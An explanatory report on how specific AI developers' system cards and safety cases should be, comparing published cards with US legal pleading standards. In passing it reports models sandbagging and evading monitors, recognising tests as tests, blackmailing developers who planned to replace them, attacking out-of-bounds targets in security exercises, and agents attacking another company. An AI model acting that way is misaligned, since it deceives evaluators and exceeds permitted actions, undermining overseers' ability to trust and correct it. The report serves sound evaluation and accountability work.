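# How Specific AI Developers' Safety Cases and System Cards Must Be

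## Safety cases, system cards and the people who review them

Companies that develop large AI models publish documents about the models' safety. The most common is the system card, which some developers call a model card. Developers issue it with a new model to report their tests, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. A safety case, which is rarer and more demanding, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms for decades, but the practice is new for AI models, and researchers are still working out how to do it.

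Developers use both safety cases and system cards to tell people outside the company that a model is safe enough to use. Those people can check or challenge the claim if the document gives the specific facts, test results and reasoning behind it, but if it gives only the verdict, they have to take the developer's word.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.) The first part is the claim, which defines "safe enough". In the paper's sketch of a safety case, risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The second part is the evidence, such as test results, reports from outsiders invited to attack the system, and forecasts of how much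 more capable the model might become after release. The third is the argument, which explains why that evidence is relevant and sufficient. The fourth is the setting, which covers who can use the model, how they can access it and which safeguards are running. The setting is also limited in time. In the sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and software tools, plus some further training, and has to write a new case once the model's capabilities exceed that allowance.

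A safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer. It must also make a claim about an outcome. A developer that shows it used the best available tests, or fully followed its own safety policy, has not yet made a safety case, because it still has to explain why following that policy keeps the risk acceptable.

The argument is the part that developers can most easily skip, since a good test result tends to look like proof of safety on its own. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the missing part the warrant, meaning the reason why the grounds offered for a claim support it. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant that the smoke alarm works, and his evidence is that it beeped when he pressed the test button this morning. His unstated warrant is that an alarm that beeps when tested will also sound when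 there is smoke. On many alarms that is only partly true, because the button checks the battery and the horn, and an alarm with a sensor full of dust can pass. Toulmin called such exceptions rebuttals, and safety engineers call them defeaters. The tenant is unlikely to think of the dust until somebody states the warrant.

### Where the two documents came from

Safety cases came from industries where, according to Buhl and colleagues, companies used to demonstrate safety by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey every rule without asking whether its plant as a whole was safe. The British Parliament had already introduced nuclear site licences after the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, and operators had to satisfy an inspectorate that their plants were safe. In July 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha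 oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation, and regulations of 1992 made this a legal duty.

Safety cases have since been widely adopted, but Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work. They found that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, while critics say they create false confidence because a good case is hard to write and about as hard to review.

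Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in a paper they posted in October 2018 and presented at a conference in January 2019. A model card was to be a short document explaining what a machine-learning model was for and how well it performed for different groups of people. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) credit Meta with extending the idea from models to whole systems, because risk arises from the way data, model and product interact, and a document about the model alone leaves out too much. OpenAI issued a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, other developers followed, and some laws now require developers to publish similar documents. Developers have also been taking up safety cases. Buhl and colleagues cited interest from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2024, and OpenAI published a statement on safety cases for training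 in September 2026.

The origins of these documents matter because operators wrote safety cases to persuade people who could refuse permission, while researchers wrote model cards to inform people who might download the model.

### System cards in late 2026

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat sort the usual contents of a system card into four categories: the system's purpose, details of the model and its data, evaluation results, and known limitations. None of these requires the developer to use the results to argue for a decision. System cards also have no standard format.

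System cards have become very long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, is roughly 250,000 characters long, or on the order of 40,000 words, including later appendices. Its ten numbered sections are a safety overview, model data and training, internal deployment, model safety, robustness (how well the model resists users who try to trick it), health, hallucinations, alignment (whether the model acts as its developer and users intend), monitorability, and preparedness, which covers the most severe risks. OpenAI amended the card on three later dates that month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

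Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. The executive summary starts with the tests that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires, which cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and alignment. It then covers cyber capabilities, safeguards and harmlessness, and the model's safety when it acts as an agent. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi put the card for that earlier model at 244 pages.

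The Opus 5.5 summary's treatment of misalignment shows how a card differs from a case. The summary gives Anthropic's overall assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, and refers the reader to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasons. A risk report is a developer's assessment of severe risks, published periodically or for one model, often with parts removed from the public version. Anthropic's report breaks its reasoning on misalignment into eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third, that severe, pervasive and so far undetected misalignment is very unlikely, rests on four smaller claims, some of which Anthropic rates only "somewhat unlikely" or "unlikely". The seventh is that its own list of threats is good enough. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models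 may recognize tests as tests more often than it believes. A sceptic can ask for the support behind a specific claim in the report, such as claim 3.3, while the summary offers only the overall rating of "low" to question.

Anthropic had written in this form before, in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. It argued that the risk of the model itself taking actions that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", and said it was leaving aside threats in which people intentionally cause the harm. Like the setting in a safety case, this exclusion shows readers what the conclusion does not cover.

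System cards contain arguments too, so the boundary between them and safety cases is not clean. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, gives a monitor less information than its predecessor's did. OpenAI released the model anyway because in its alignment tests Astra respected restrictions more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It justified relying on those results by saying that a model's underlying alignment is the main protection against misaligned behaviour and monitoring is an additional layer. Because OpenAI stated its reasoning, readers can challenge it, for example by pointing out that Astra sometimes recognizes the tests as tests. A safety case consists of such arguments, while a card includes them only where the developer chooses to.

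### Thresholds, elicitation and sandbagging

Most of the evidence in these documents comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Developers compare the results with thresholds set out in their company-wide safety frameworks. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer says it must add safeguards or stop. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The "Critical" level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic similarly distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which concern existing weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. Crossing a threshold does not necessarily prevent a release. OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity,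 with stronger protections.

Nobody can ethically test whether a novice with a chatbot could make a pathogen, so the developer has to measure a related ability. For the High level, OpenAI relies chiefly on four sets of questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong, each with a pass mark based on human experts' scores. Astra beat the mark on three, and OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI justifies relying on these tests with a hypothesis, which it labels as such, that laboratory skill, especially tacit skill, is one of the main obstacles for a would-be attacker. Because the hypothesis is explicit, a biologist who thinks the real obstacle lies elsewhere can dispute it directly.

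Elicitation is the effort a tester makes, through prompts, tools or further training, to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation yields a low score that is poor evidence of what the model can do, which is why OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound. On 60 questions about tacit knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert mark of 80%. Many of its failures were refusals to answer, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90%. Neither figure is the model's true ability, but whether Astra passed or failed depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. A reader who saw only the first score would have overestimated how much the test had ruled out.

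Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could evade even monitors built to catch it. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list elicitation and sandbagging among the open problems. They concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

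### Four kinds of reader

Buhl and colleagues describe a three-stage process in which the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. The term "reviewer" is too broad for judging how specific a document must be, because reviewers differ so much in what they can see. The finer division below is this report's own.

| Reader | What they can see | What they can decide |
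| --- | --- | --- |
| The public, including academics and journalists | The published document, minus anything the developer removed | Whether to believe it, use the model or complain |
| A reviewer under a confidentiality agreement | Whatever unpublished material or model access the developer agrees to give | What to conclude, and what to publish as far as the agreement allows |
| An auditor | The internal records needed to check a claim against a standard fixed beforehand | Whether to sign an opinion, qualify it or refuse |
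| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whether the developer may go ahead, or must change course or pay, where a statute gives that power |

Outside testers see things the public cannot. For the Astra card, the AI Security Institute built a new test in which the model faced hard, simulated security exercises with internet access apparently left on by accident. OpenAI reports that the Institute found Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 once the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The Institute is a government body but not a regulator, and it could not have blocked the release. Outside groups, including the evaluation organization METR, also tested Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that external testing was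 consistent with its own finding on AI research, but that sentence does not explain what the testers tried or what result would have been inconsistent.

A review is meaningful if it could change the conclusion, which depends partly on when the review happens. In the process that Buhl and colleagues at the Institute describe, the reviewer can reject a safety case and send it back before it reaches the decision-maker, who can also reject it. Members of the public who read a system card on release day are reading about a decision the developer has already made. They may persuade the developer to correct the next version of the card or handle the next model differently.

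The value of a review also depends on access, as the research group Apollo's work on Astra shows. OpenAI reports that Apollo had three days of testing, with the model's reasoning visible for two of them. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of the samples contained remarks by Astra that it was being tested. Given this awareness and the short window, Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Evidence of serious sabotage could have changed OpenAI's conclusion, but finding little misbehaviour in three days could not do much to confirm it.

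## When a safety assurance is conclusory

A conclusory assurance is a statement that a system is safe, or that a safeguard is sufficient, without the facts and reasoning that support it. The term comes from law, where courts give no weight to allegations that state only a conclusion. Whether an assurance is conclusory depends on everything the developer has published, not just the sentence that states it. For example, Anthropic's one-word rating of misalignment risk is not conclusory, because its risk report gives the reasons.

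This report uses its own working test for whether an assurance is conclusory, which asks two questions. First, does the developer state facts that the claim depends on and that a doubter could check? The date of a test is easy to check, for example, but it does not support the claim. Second, does the developer say what finding would show the claim to be wrong? Otherwise, a developer can publish pages of accurate scores and never connect them to its conclusion. If no score would have counted against the claim, the model's actual score is little reason to believe it.

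### Vague, false, sincere and weak claims

An assurance can be quite precise and still be conclusory. "We take cyber risk seriously" is vague and hardly makes a claim. "The model does not reach the High threshold" refers to a level that OpenAI has defined in writing, but it is conclusory if OpenAI publishes nothing else.

A conclusory assurance can be true, since a developer might run excellent tests and publish only the verdict. But if a specific claim is false, somebody has a chance of finding out. OpenAI could correct Astra's health scores because it had published particular numbers from a particular test, whereas the statement that a model "performs well on health" is too vague to ever need correcting.

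An engineer's assurance that a model is safe can be sincere and still be conclusory. Judgement is unavoidable where nobody can run the real experiment, but her opinion is conclusory until she gives its basis.

Specific claims with weak evidence are the hardest to distinguish from conclusory ones, because neither satisfies a doubter. Meta once relied on its own tests to rule out dangerous cyber capabilities in a model. Stein-Perlman (2025) reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Meta's elicitation was extremely poor, and that when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He thinks the model did lack dangerous capabilities, but Meta's reasoning was still wrong. Because outsiders could repeat the tests, they could show that Meta needed better evidence.

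Some developers give no assurance at all. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the system card for DeepSeek's V3.2 model did not mention safety evaluations, and that DeepSeek might have run some without sharing them. Readers learn about as little from such a card as from a conclusory one, but it gives them no assurance to rely on by mistake.

### Five forms in published documents

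A conclusory assurance is perhaps easiest to miss when it relies on an undefined term, because the sentence can sound like a measurement. xAI wrote in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that "our mitigations are able to curtail a majority of the risk." It then described a test of whether the model refuses to help with serious crimes, such as making weapons or hacking. Outsiders can check a refusal rate, but to check "a majority of the risk" they would need to know what the whole risk is and how much of it a given refusal rate removes.

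In other cases the developer gives results without explaining why they support its conclusion. Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because "it does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages." It shared results from six multiple-choice tests. Stein-Perlman objected that DeepMind did not compare these results with human performance, so readers could not tell whether it thought the model was less capable than an expert or thought it was safe even if more capable.

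A developer may also appeal to somebody's overall judgement. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group "reviewed the results of our Preparedness evaluations and determined" that neither model reached the High threshold in any tracked category. The card then describes the evaluations, which is much better than giving only the group's conclusion. But where the scores do not obviously support that conclusion, readers have to trust it without having heard the group's discussion.

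Developers often name a safeguard without describing it. xAI said in 2025 that it had "deployed filters" against abuse related to biological and chemical weapons. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) points out that xAI did not say what the filters were or how well they worked. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the security risks around its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without saying which kinds of thieves it could keep out.

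Finally, a developer can mention a test and leave out the result. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber capabilities but did not share the results. Anthropic gave more detail for Claude Opus 4, reporting "generally higher performance" than an earlier model on three simulated networks, but it gave no figure. The earlier model had already passed two of the three, so the missing figure was probably high. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published shortly before the model's release, cites "retrospective testing" for the company's belief that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company. A reader would need to know how many attacks OpenAI replayed and how many got through to check that claim. OpenAI did promise more details of its testing in the system card.

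### Stein-Perlman's review and the replies

On 9 June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, published a review of the dangerous-capability reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the companies usually did not explain why their results indicated safety.

His clearest case is OpenAI's assessment of biological risk. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", meaning they could not yet do so. It reported four tests. Its o3 model did so well on one that OpenAI called the test saturated, and it matched or beat the human experts on the other three. These look like the scores of a model that can already give novices meaningful help. There may be a good reason to think otherwise, but OpenAI did not give one or say what scores would have changed its mind.

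Anthropic said that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that Sonnet 4, released at the same time, "remained below the thresholds of concern". Many of the tests had thresholds, but Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic mostly did not explain what these thresholds meant or which tests the conclusion depended on. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this does not rule out both being dangerous.

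OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises where the solver must find a hidden string of text. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not give a number for "sufficiently". DeepMind's cyber assurance was better supported, because its scores were low enough to suggest its conclusion, though it did not state its threshold either.

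The rest of the review concerns elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24. METR had earlier scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models, although Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman said he cherry-picked these examples because there was too little public information for a systematic analysis. They are good evidence that reported scores can be far too low, but we can't infer much from them about how often this happens. His complaint about missing explanations is better supported, because anyone can confirm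 it by reading the cards.

Nobody who replied identified themselves as working for one of the companies. A commenter called sanxiyn backed the point about elicitation, claiming to have used Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown software flaws that were then being disclosed. M. Y. Zuo asked who gets to decide what a good evaluation is. Another commenter, perepelart, complained that Anthropic had given only a few lines to tests in which Claude blackmailed developers who planned to replace it. Stein-Perlman answered that his review was about capability tests because those were what the companies' safety claims rested on. (Anthropic published a fuller account of the blackmail soon afterwards.)

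Noosphere89, an anonymous commenter, partly defended the companies. The commenter argued that current tests do not require long memory or continuous learning, so a model can beat experts on them and still be of limited use to a real attacker. If so, very high thresholds are reasonable. The cards were missing this kind of warrant. Had a company published the argument, biologists could have said whether making a pathogen depends on long memory. Noosphere89 still thought Anthropic's lack of openness about its reasoning was a problem, and could not see why the company had cleared one model and not the other.

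Stein-Perlman wished that companies would explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he said "should be easy". A commenter on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why companies would bother, since the commenter thought the reports exist to show the public and shareholders that the company is thinking about safety. Stein-Perlman was not confident that the reports mattered much either, and he did not expect evaluation results to have much effect on what companies released.

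### What later documents have fixed

Within about two months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They then had to show that their safeguards worked, rather than explain why a model with expert-level scores was safe. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman credits OpenAI and especially Anthropic with a reasonable outline of their safeguards against misuse and decent evidence of robustness, though not a full safety case. DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards.

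Thresholds are clearer than they were. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and sets each critical level at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of Google's document by the tracking service ConductAtlas, Google disclosed that the next version had reached a lower "alert" threshold in cyber but not the critical level. Readers can tell from this roughly how close the model is to the critical level, which they could not tell from a bare "not reached."

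OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.5 largely passes the two-question test on cyber. OpenAI quoted its definition of the Critical level, which requires a model to develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. It then had the model attack widely used, hardened software projects and reported that the model produced no functional exploit of critical severity in their standard configurations. A reader can see what a bad result would have been. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) restated the definition in everyday language.

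The same card reports how well OpenAI's classifiers caught misbehaviour of "Level 3" severity but doesn't define Level 3, which thezvi complained about in *GPT 5.5*. He also wanted scores for the previous Pro model, because without them nobody could tell how far the new one had advanced. And he could not judge whether 0.0112 was a good score on the card's only measure of bias.

Meta and xAI were initially less specific than other developers. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compares eight release documents and rates Meta's report on its later Muse Spark model among the strongest, because Meta states the risk before safeguards, describes the safeguards, and then states the remaining risk. In the introduction to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI promises to describe both its method and its results for each dangerous capability it assesses.

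Samadi also praises the Claude 4 card that Stein-Perlman criticized, but they were looking at different claims. Samadi admires Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4 and would therefore add protections. A developer needs little evidence to say this, because the admission goes against its own interest. Anthropic needed much more evidence to say that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold and so did not need those protections.

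### Counting the claims in the GPT-5 card

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues went through a whole card claim by claim rather than picking out bad passages. Two annotators, with a third expert helping to settle disagreements, found 74 claims about what GPT-5 could or could not do and which threats OpenAI said it had mitigated. The researchers then inferred 22 requirements that the claims seemed meant to satisfy, such as "GPT-5 shall be fair". They worded these requirements themselves because OpenAI had not written its requirements down in the card.

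Of the 74 claims, 29 concern chemical and biological capabilities and one concerns fairness. For fairness, OpenAI reported raw results from BBQ, a benchmark that tests for social bias, but did not define fairness or say which kinds of unfairness it meant. Readers can check the results but cannot tell what score would have counted as unfair. On emotional dependency, OpenAI described research it intended to do, so the annotators had no model behaviour to assess.

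Khuu and colleagues also diagrammed some of the arguments, using a notation derived from Toulmin's scheme. OpenAI treats biology and chemistry under one heading. When the researchers separated them, they found that the chemistry argument rested on a single threshold assessment plus the safeguards, while the biology argument had three further lines of support. The safeguards made up half the evidence in the diagram, and "safeguard" was one of the terms the annotators had to define themselves.

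The researchers counted claims but did not assess their strength, so a requirement with one claim could be better supported than one with 29. They studied a single card and did not interview the people who wrote it. They report that their findings are consistent with an earlier, preliminary look at cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much broader and shallower count, covering 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model, and only nine of those had the result available by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure that did not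 meet the firm's rule.

Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports a rule that puts the first question in the test above into practice. A release counted only if the developer had published a figure or a substantive finding, for example on harmful output, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the developer had evaluated the model, or trained it to be safe, did not count. DeepSeek, for instance, writes in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks. This may well be true, but the statement gives no result for any particular release.

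SemiAnalysis did not apply anything like the second question. It counted a release that reported a single toxicity score, even if the developer had not explained what the score showed, so probably fewer than 31 releases would pass the whole test. It was stricter about smaller versions of a model, which did not get credit for the main model's results, so a company that issues many sizes of each model will look worse. For reasons like this, SemiAnalysis warned against treating the companies' percentages as a safety ranking. It also stressed that it had measured what companies published, and that they may have run tests they did not publish.

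SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% does not establish that Chinese companies disclose less. A fair comparison would require counting every American release in the same way, including small versions.

### Rewriting an assurance in five steps

Suppose a developer writes that "the model poses no significant cyber risk". The developer, the tests and the numbers below are invented.

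1. The developer defines "significant". *The model cannot break into well-protected, widely used software through a previously unknown flaw unless an expert helps it.* A reader can now see what the claim leaves out, such as phishing emails and attacks on old, unpatched machines, and can object that those matter more.

2. It names a test and gives the result. *We set the model to attack 40 such programs, and it broke into none.* Another tester can try the same thing, and a reader can work out how much zero out of 40 proves. If the true success rate were p, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)^40, which falls to 5% when p is about 7%. So even if the 40 programs are a fair sample, the result does not rule out that the model could break into one program in 15.

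3. It describes the conditions. *We switched the safeguards off, gave the model standard hacking tools and allowed ten attempts per program.* The reader can now tell that the model failed and did not simply refuse, and can ask whether a real attacker would make a thousand attempts. In Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the complaint is that most companies report tests either with safeguards or without them, when readers need both.

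4. It supplies the warrant. *Professional testers broke into 11 of the 40, so the test can detect the skill, and an attacker without that skill would need the model to do all the work.* A reader can check whether the professionals had the same tools and time. The stated reason also makes a defeater easier to spot, namely a fairly skilled attacker who does the one step the model cannot.

5. It says what would prove it wrong. *We will withdraw this claim if anyone gets the model to break into one such program without expert help.* Outside testers now know what to look for, and the developer will find it hard to explain away a success as something it had expected all along.

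The new version is five sentences long, which adds little to a card the length of a short book. It also makes a much narrower claim than the original. "No significant cyber risk" seemed to cover fraud, known flaws and help for skilled attackers, and the developer has tested for none of these. To make the broader claim, it would have to test for them too.

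## What courts require of an allegation and of an expert opinion

American courts have argued for decades about when a conclusion must be supported by facts, and how many facts are enough. A person who sues in a US federal court begins by filing a complaint, which sets out what the defendant did and why the law provides a remedy. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the plaintiff would have no case even if every fact in the complaint were true. If the judge denies the motion, the lawsuit moves on to discovery, when each side can make the other hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The judge therefore usually rules on the motion before seeing any evidence, and has to decide from the complaint whether the plaintiff has said enough to proceed to discovery.

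How much detail courts require depends on the kind of case. After describing each standard below, this report applies it to the same invented claim by a developer: *Our model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, as its low test scores show.* These applications are only analogies, because the rules bind the parties to a lawsuit, not companies that publish system cards. Whether the comparison is fair to developers is a separate question.

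### Fair notice

Under Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which date from 1938, a complaint needs only "a short and plain statement of the claim" showing that the plaintiff has a right to a remedy. Older rules had required plaintiffs to plead facts, and lawyers wasted a lot of time arguing over what counted as a fact. *Notice Pleading's Quiet Return* (Reinert, 2025) cites an earlier scholar's observation that the drafters of Rule 8 deliberately avoided the words "fact" and "conclusion".

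The Supreme Court explained how little Rule 8 demanded in *Conley v. Gibson* (1957). Black railway workers in Houston had sued their union. They said that in May 1954 the railroad had pretended to abolish 45 jobs held by Black workers and then given almost all of those jobs to white workers, and that the union had ignored repeated pleas for help. The union objected that the workers had not set out specific facts to support their general charge of discrimination, but the Court held that they did not have to. A complaint had to give the defendant fair notice of the claim and its grounds, and a judge should dismiss it only if it was clear that the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" that would entitle him to win. Justice Black wrote for the Court that such brief pleading was possible because discovery would bring out the details later.

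Couture (2010), in *Conley v. Gibson's "No Set of Facts" Test*, argues that the "no set of facts" sentence tested whether the law offers a remedy for the thing alleged, not whether the plaintiff had alleged enough facts. The literal reading, which she rejects, would let nearly every complaint through, because helpful facts might always turn up. "Fair notice" is not much clearer, because courts still have to decide what the notice must cover, as Steinman (2020) points out in *Notice Pleading in Exile*. The workers' complaint was fairly specific, since it gave a month, a number of jobs and the race of the people who got them.

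The developer's claim would probably meet this standard. A reader knows what the developer is claiming and roughly why, and nobody can rule out that the tests were excellent. The developer would not have to name any of its tests. Courts can tolerate that only because the other side can ask about them later.

### Plausibility

Fifty years later, the Supreme Court required more of an allegation in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). The 1984 breakup of AT&T had left regional telephone monopolies, and a 1996 law made them share their networks with new competitors. Two customers sued the four big companies that remained, on behalf of local telephone and internet subscribers. They alleged that the companies had conspired to keep newcomers out and to stay off each other's territory. Their main ground was that the companies had all behaved in the same way.

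Antitrust law forbids firms to agree not to compete, but it does not forbid them to behave alike. The Supreme Court held that the companies' similar behaviour was as consistent with each acting in its own interest as with a conspiracy. Each had its own reasons to resist competitors that it was obliged to supply at wholesale prices, and former monopolists could be expected to stay where they were. The plaintiffs alleged an agreement outright, but the Court would not accept "labels and conclusions" as facts. They needed facts that made an agreement plausible, meaning enough to raise a reasonable expectation that discovery would turn up evidence of one. The Court insisted that this was not a test of probability, and a complaint can go forward even if the judge thinks the plaintiff will almost certainly lose. The Court also retired *Conley*'s famous phrase.

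The plaintiffs' complaint against the telephone companies ran to at least 64 numbered paragraphs, but apart from a seven-year period it gave no time, place or person for the supposed agreement. In a footnote, the Court compared it with the official model form for a negligence claim, which says only that the defendant drove into the plaintiff on a particular highway at a particular date and time, but that is enough for the driver to know what to answer.

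The low scores in the developer's claim are like the companies' similar behaviour. We would expect them if the model could not help with a weapon, but also if the questions had little to do with making one. The developer would have to explain how the questions relate to making a weapon, for instance by saying that they cover the laboratory steps at which would-be attackers tend to fail.

The Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) extended the plausibility standard to all federal civil cases and set out a procedure for applying it. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim, was one of 184 people whom the authorities classed as "of high interest" after the September 11 attacks. They kept him locked in his cell for 23 hours a day, and he said that guards beat him. He sued dozens of officials, including John Ashcroft, the former Attorney General, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI. To win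 against these two, he had to show that they had themselves adopted the detention policy because of religion, race or national origin, not just that they knew about their subordinates' prejudice.

A judge can begin by setting aside allegations that are only conclusions. Iqbal had alleged that the two men "willfully and maliciously agreed" to his treatment because of his religion and race, and that Ashcroft was the policy's "principal architect". The Court disregarded both allegations because they repeated the legal definition of discrimination without adding facts, though it said it did not find them far-fetched.

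The judge then takes the remaining factual allegations as true and asks whether they make the claim plausible. Iqbal alleged that the FBI under Mueller had arrested thousands of Arab Muslim men, and that Ashcroft and Mueller had approved harsh detention until the FBI cleared each detainee. The Court thought there was a more obvious explanation than discrimination, because the hijackers had been Arab Muslims and a lawful search for their associates would also fall mostly on Arab Muslims. It held five to four that the complaint was insufficient and refused Iqbal even limited discovery against Ashcroft and Mueller.

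Justice Souter, who had written the *Twombly* opinion, dissented because he thought the majority had read the key allegations in isolation from the rest of the complaint. His objection seems fair. "Ashcroft was the principal architect" looks like a factual statement about who designed a policy, and whether it is a bare conclusion depends on the allegations around it. Whether the one-word risk rating in Anthropic's system card is a bare conclusion likewise depends on the text around it.

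A reader applying the *Iqbal* procedure would strike out "cannot help anyone build a biological weapon", and probably "low" as well, because the developer has not given the number that "low" describes. The only remaining fact would be that the developer ran some tests. If the developer added that the model scored 31% on 200 questions about failed laboratory work, where experts average 70%, those facts would make it plausible that the model is a poor substitute for an expert, but not that a novice would learn nothing from it.

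### Particulars of a fraud

Rule 9(b) sets a higher standard for fraud. A plaintiff must state the circumstances of the fraud "with particularity", which courts usually take to mean the who, what, when, where and how. A fraud accusation can ruin a reputation, and a vague one is hard to answer. A buyer who says a car dealer "defrauded me about the mileage" has not met the rule. He is more likely to meet it if he says the salesman told him on 3 March that the car had done 40,000 miles, when the garage's records show 90,000.

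The rule requires less detail about what the dealer knew or intended, which a plaintiff can allege "generally". Iqbal's lawyers relied on that word, but the Supreme Court held that it only excused him from the stricter standard for fraud. He still had to allege facts that made the discriminatory intent plausible.

Under Rule 9(b), the developer would have to say who tested the model, which version they tested and when, whether the safeguards were on, what the questions covered and what the scores were. These details would give another tester most of what she needed to repeat the work. But the developer could supply all of them without explaining why a low score means that the model cannot help.

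### Securities fraud and rival explanations

The strictest of these standards applies to shareholders who sue a company for misleading them, as they often do when its share price falls. Congress thought many of these lawsuits were abusive, so in 1995 it passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. The Act's pleading rule in the U.S. Code requires an investor to identify each statement she says was misleading and explain why it was misleading. If an allegation rests on her belief, she must also state all the facts on which she formed that belief. FindLaw explains that a general allegation that a company's accounts broke accounting rules is not enough.

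The important addition is that the developer would have to explain why low scores show that the model cannot help, which is the warrant that Rule 9(b) lets it leave out. If its belief rested partly on something other than the scores, such as a forecast or an adviser's opinion, it would have to describe that too.

The investor must also state facts that give rise to a "strong inference" that the defendant meant to deceive. Congress wanted a uniform standard, but the appeals courts disagreed about how strong the inference had to be, according to *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2007), a *Harvard Law Review* article. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007). Richard Notebaert, the chief executive of Tellabs, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks, had assured investors that demand was strong. Shareholders alleged that demand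 for the company's main product was falling at the time. After a judge dismissed their first complaint, they filed a more detailed one that drew on 27 confidential sources.

The appeals court had asked only whether a reasonable person could infer from the complaint that Notebaert meant to deceive. The Supreme Court said that judges must also consider innocent explanations, because the strength of an inference depends on the alternatives. The inference of fraud must be "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference". The plaintiff does not have to refute every alternative, and if the guilty and innocent explanations are equally compelling, the case goes on.

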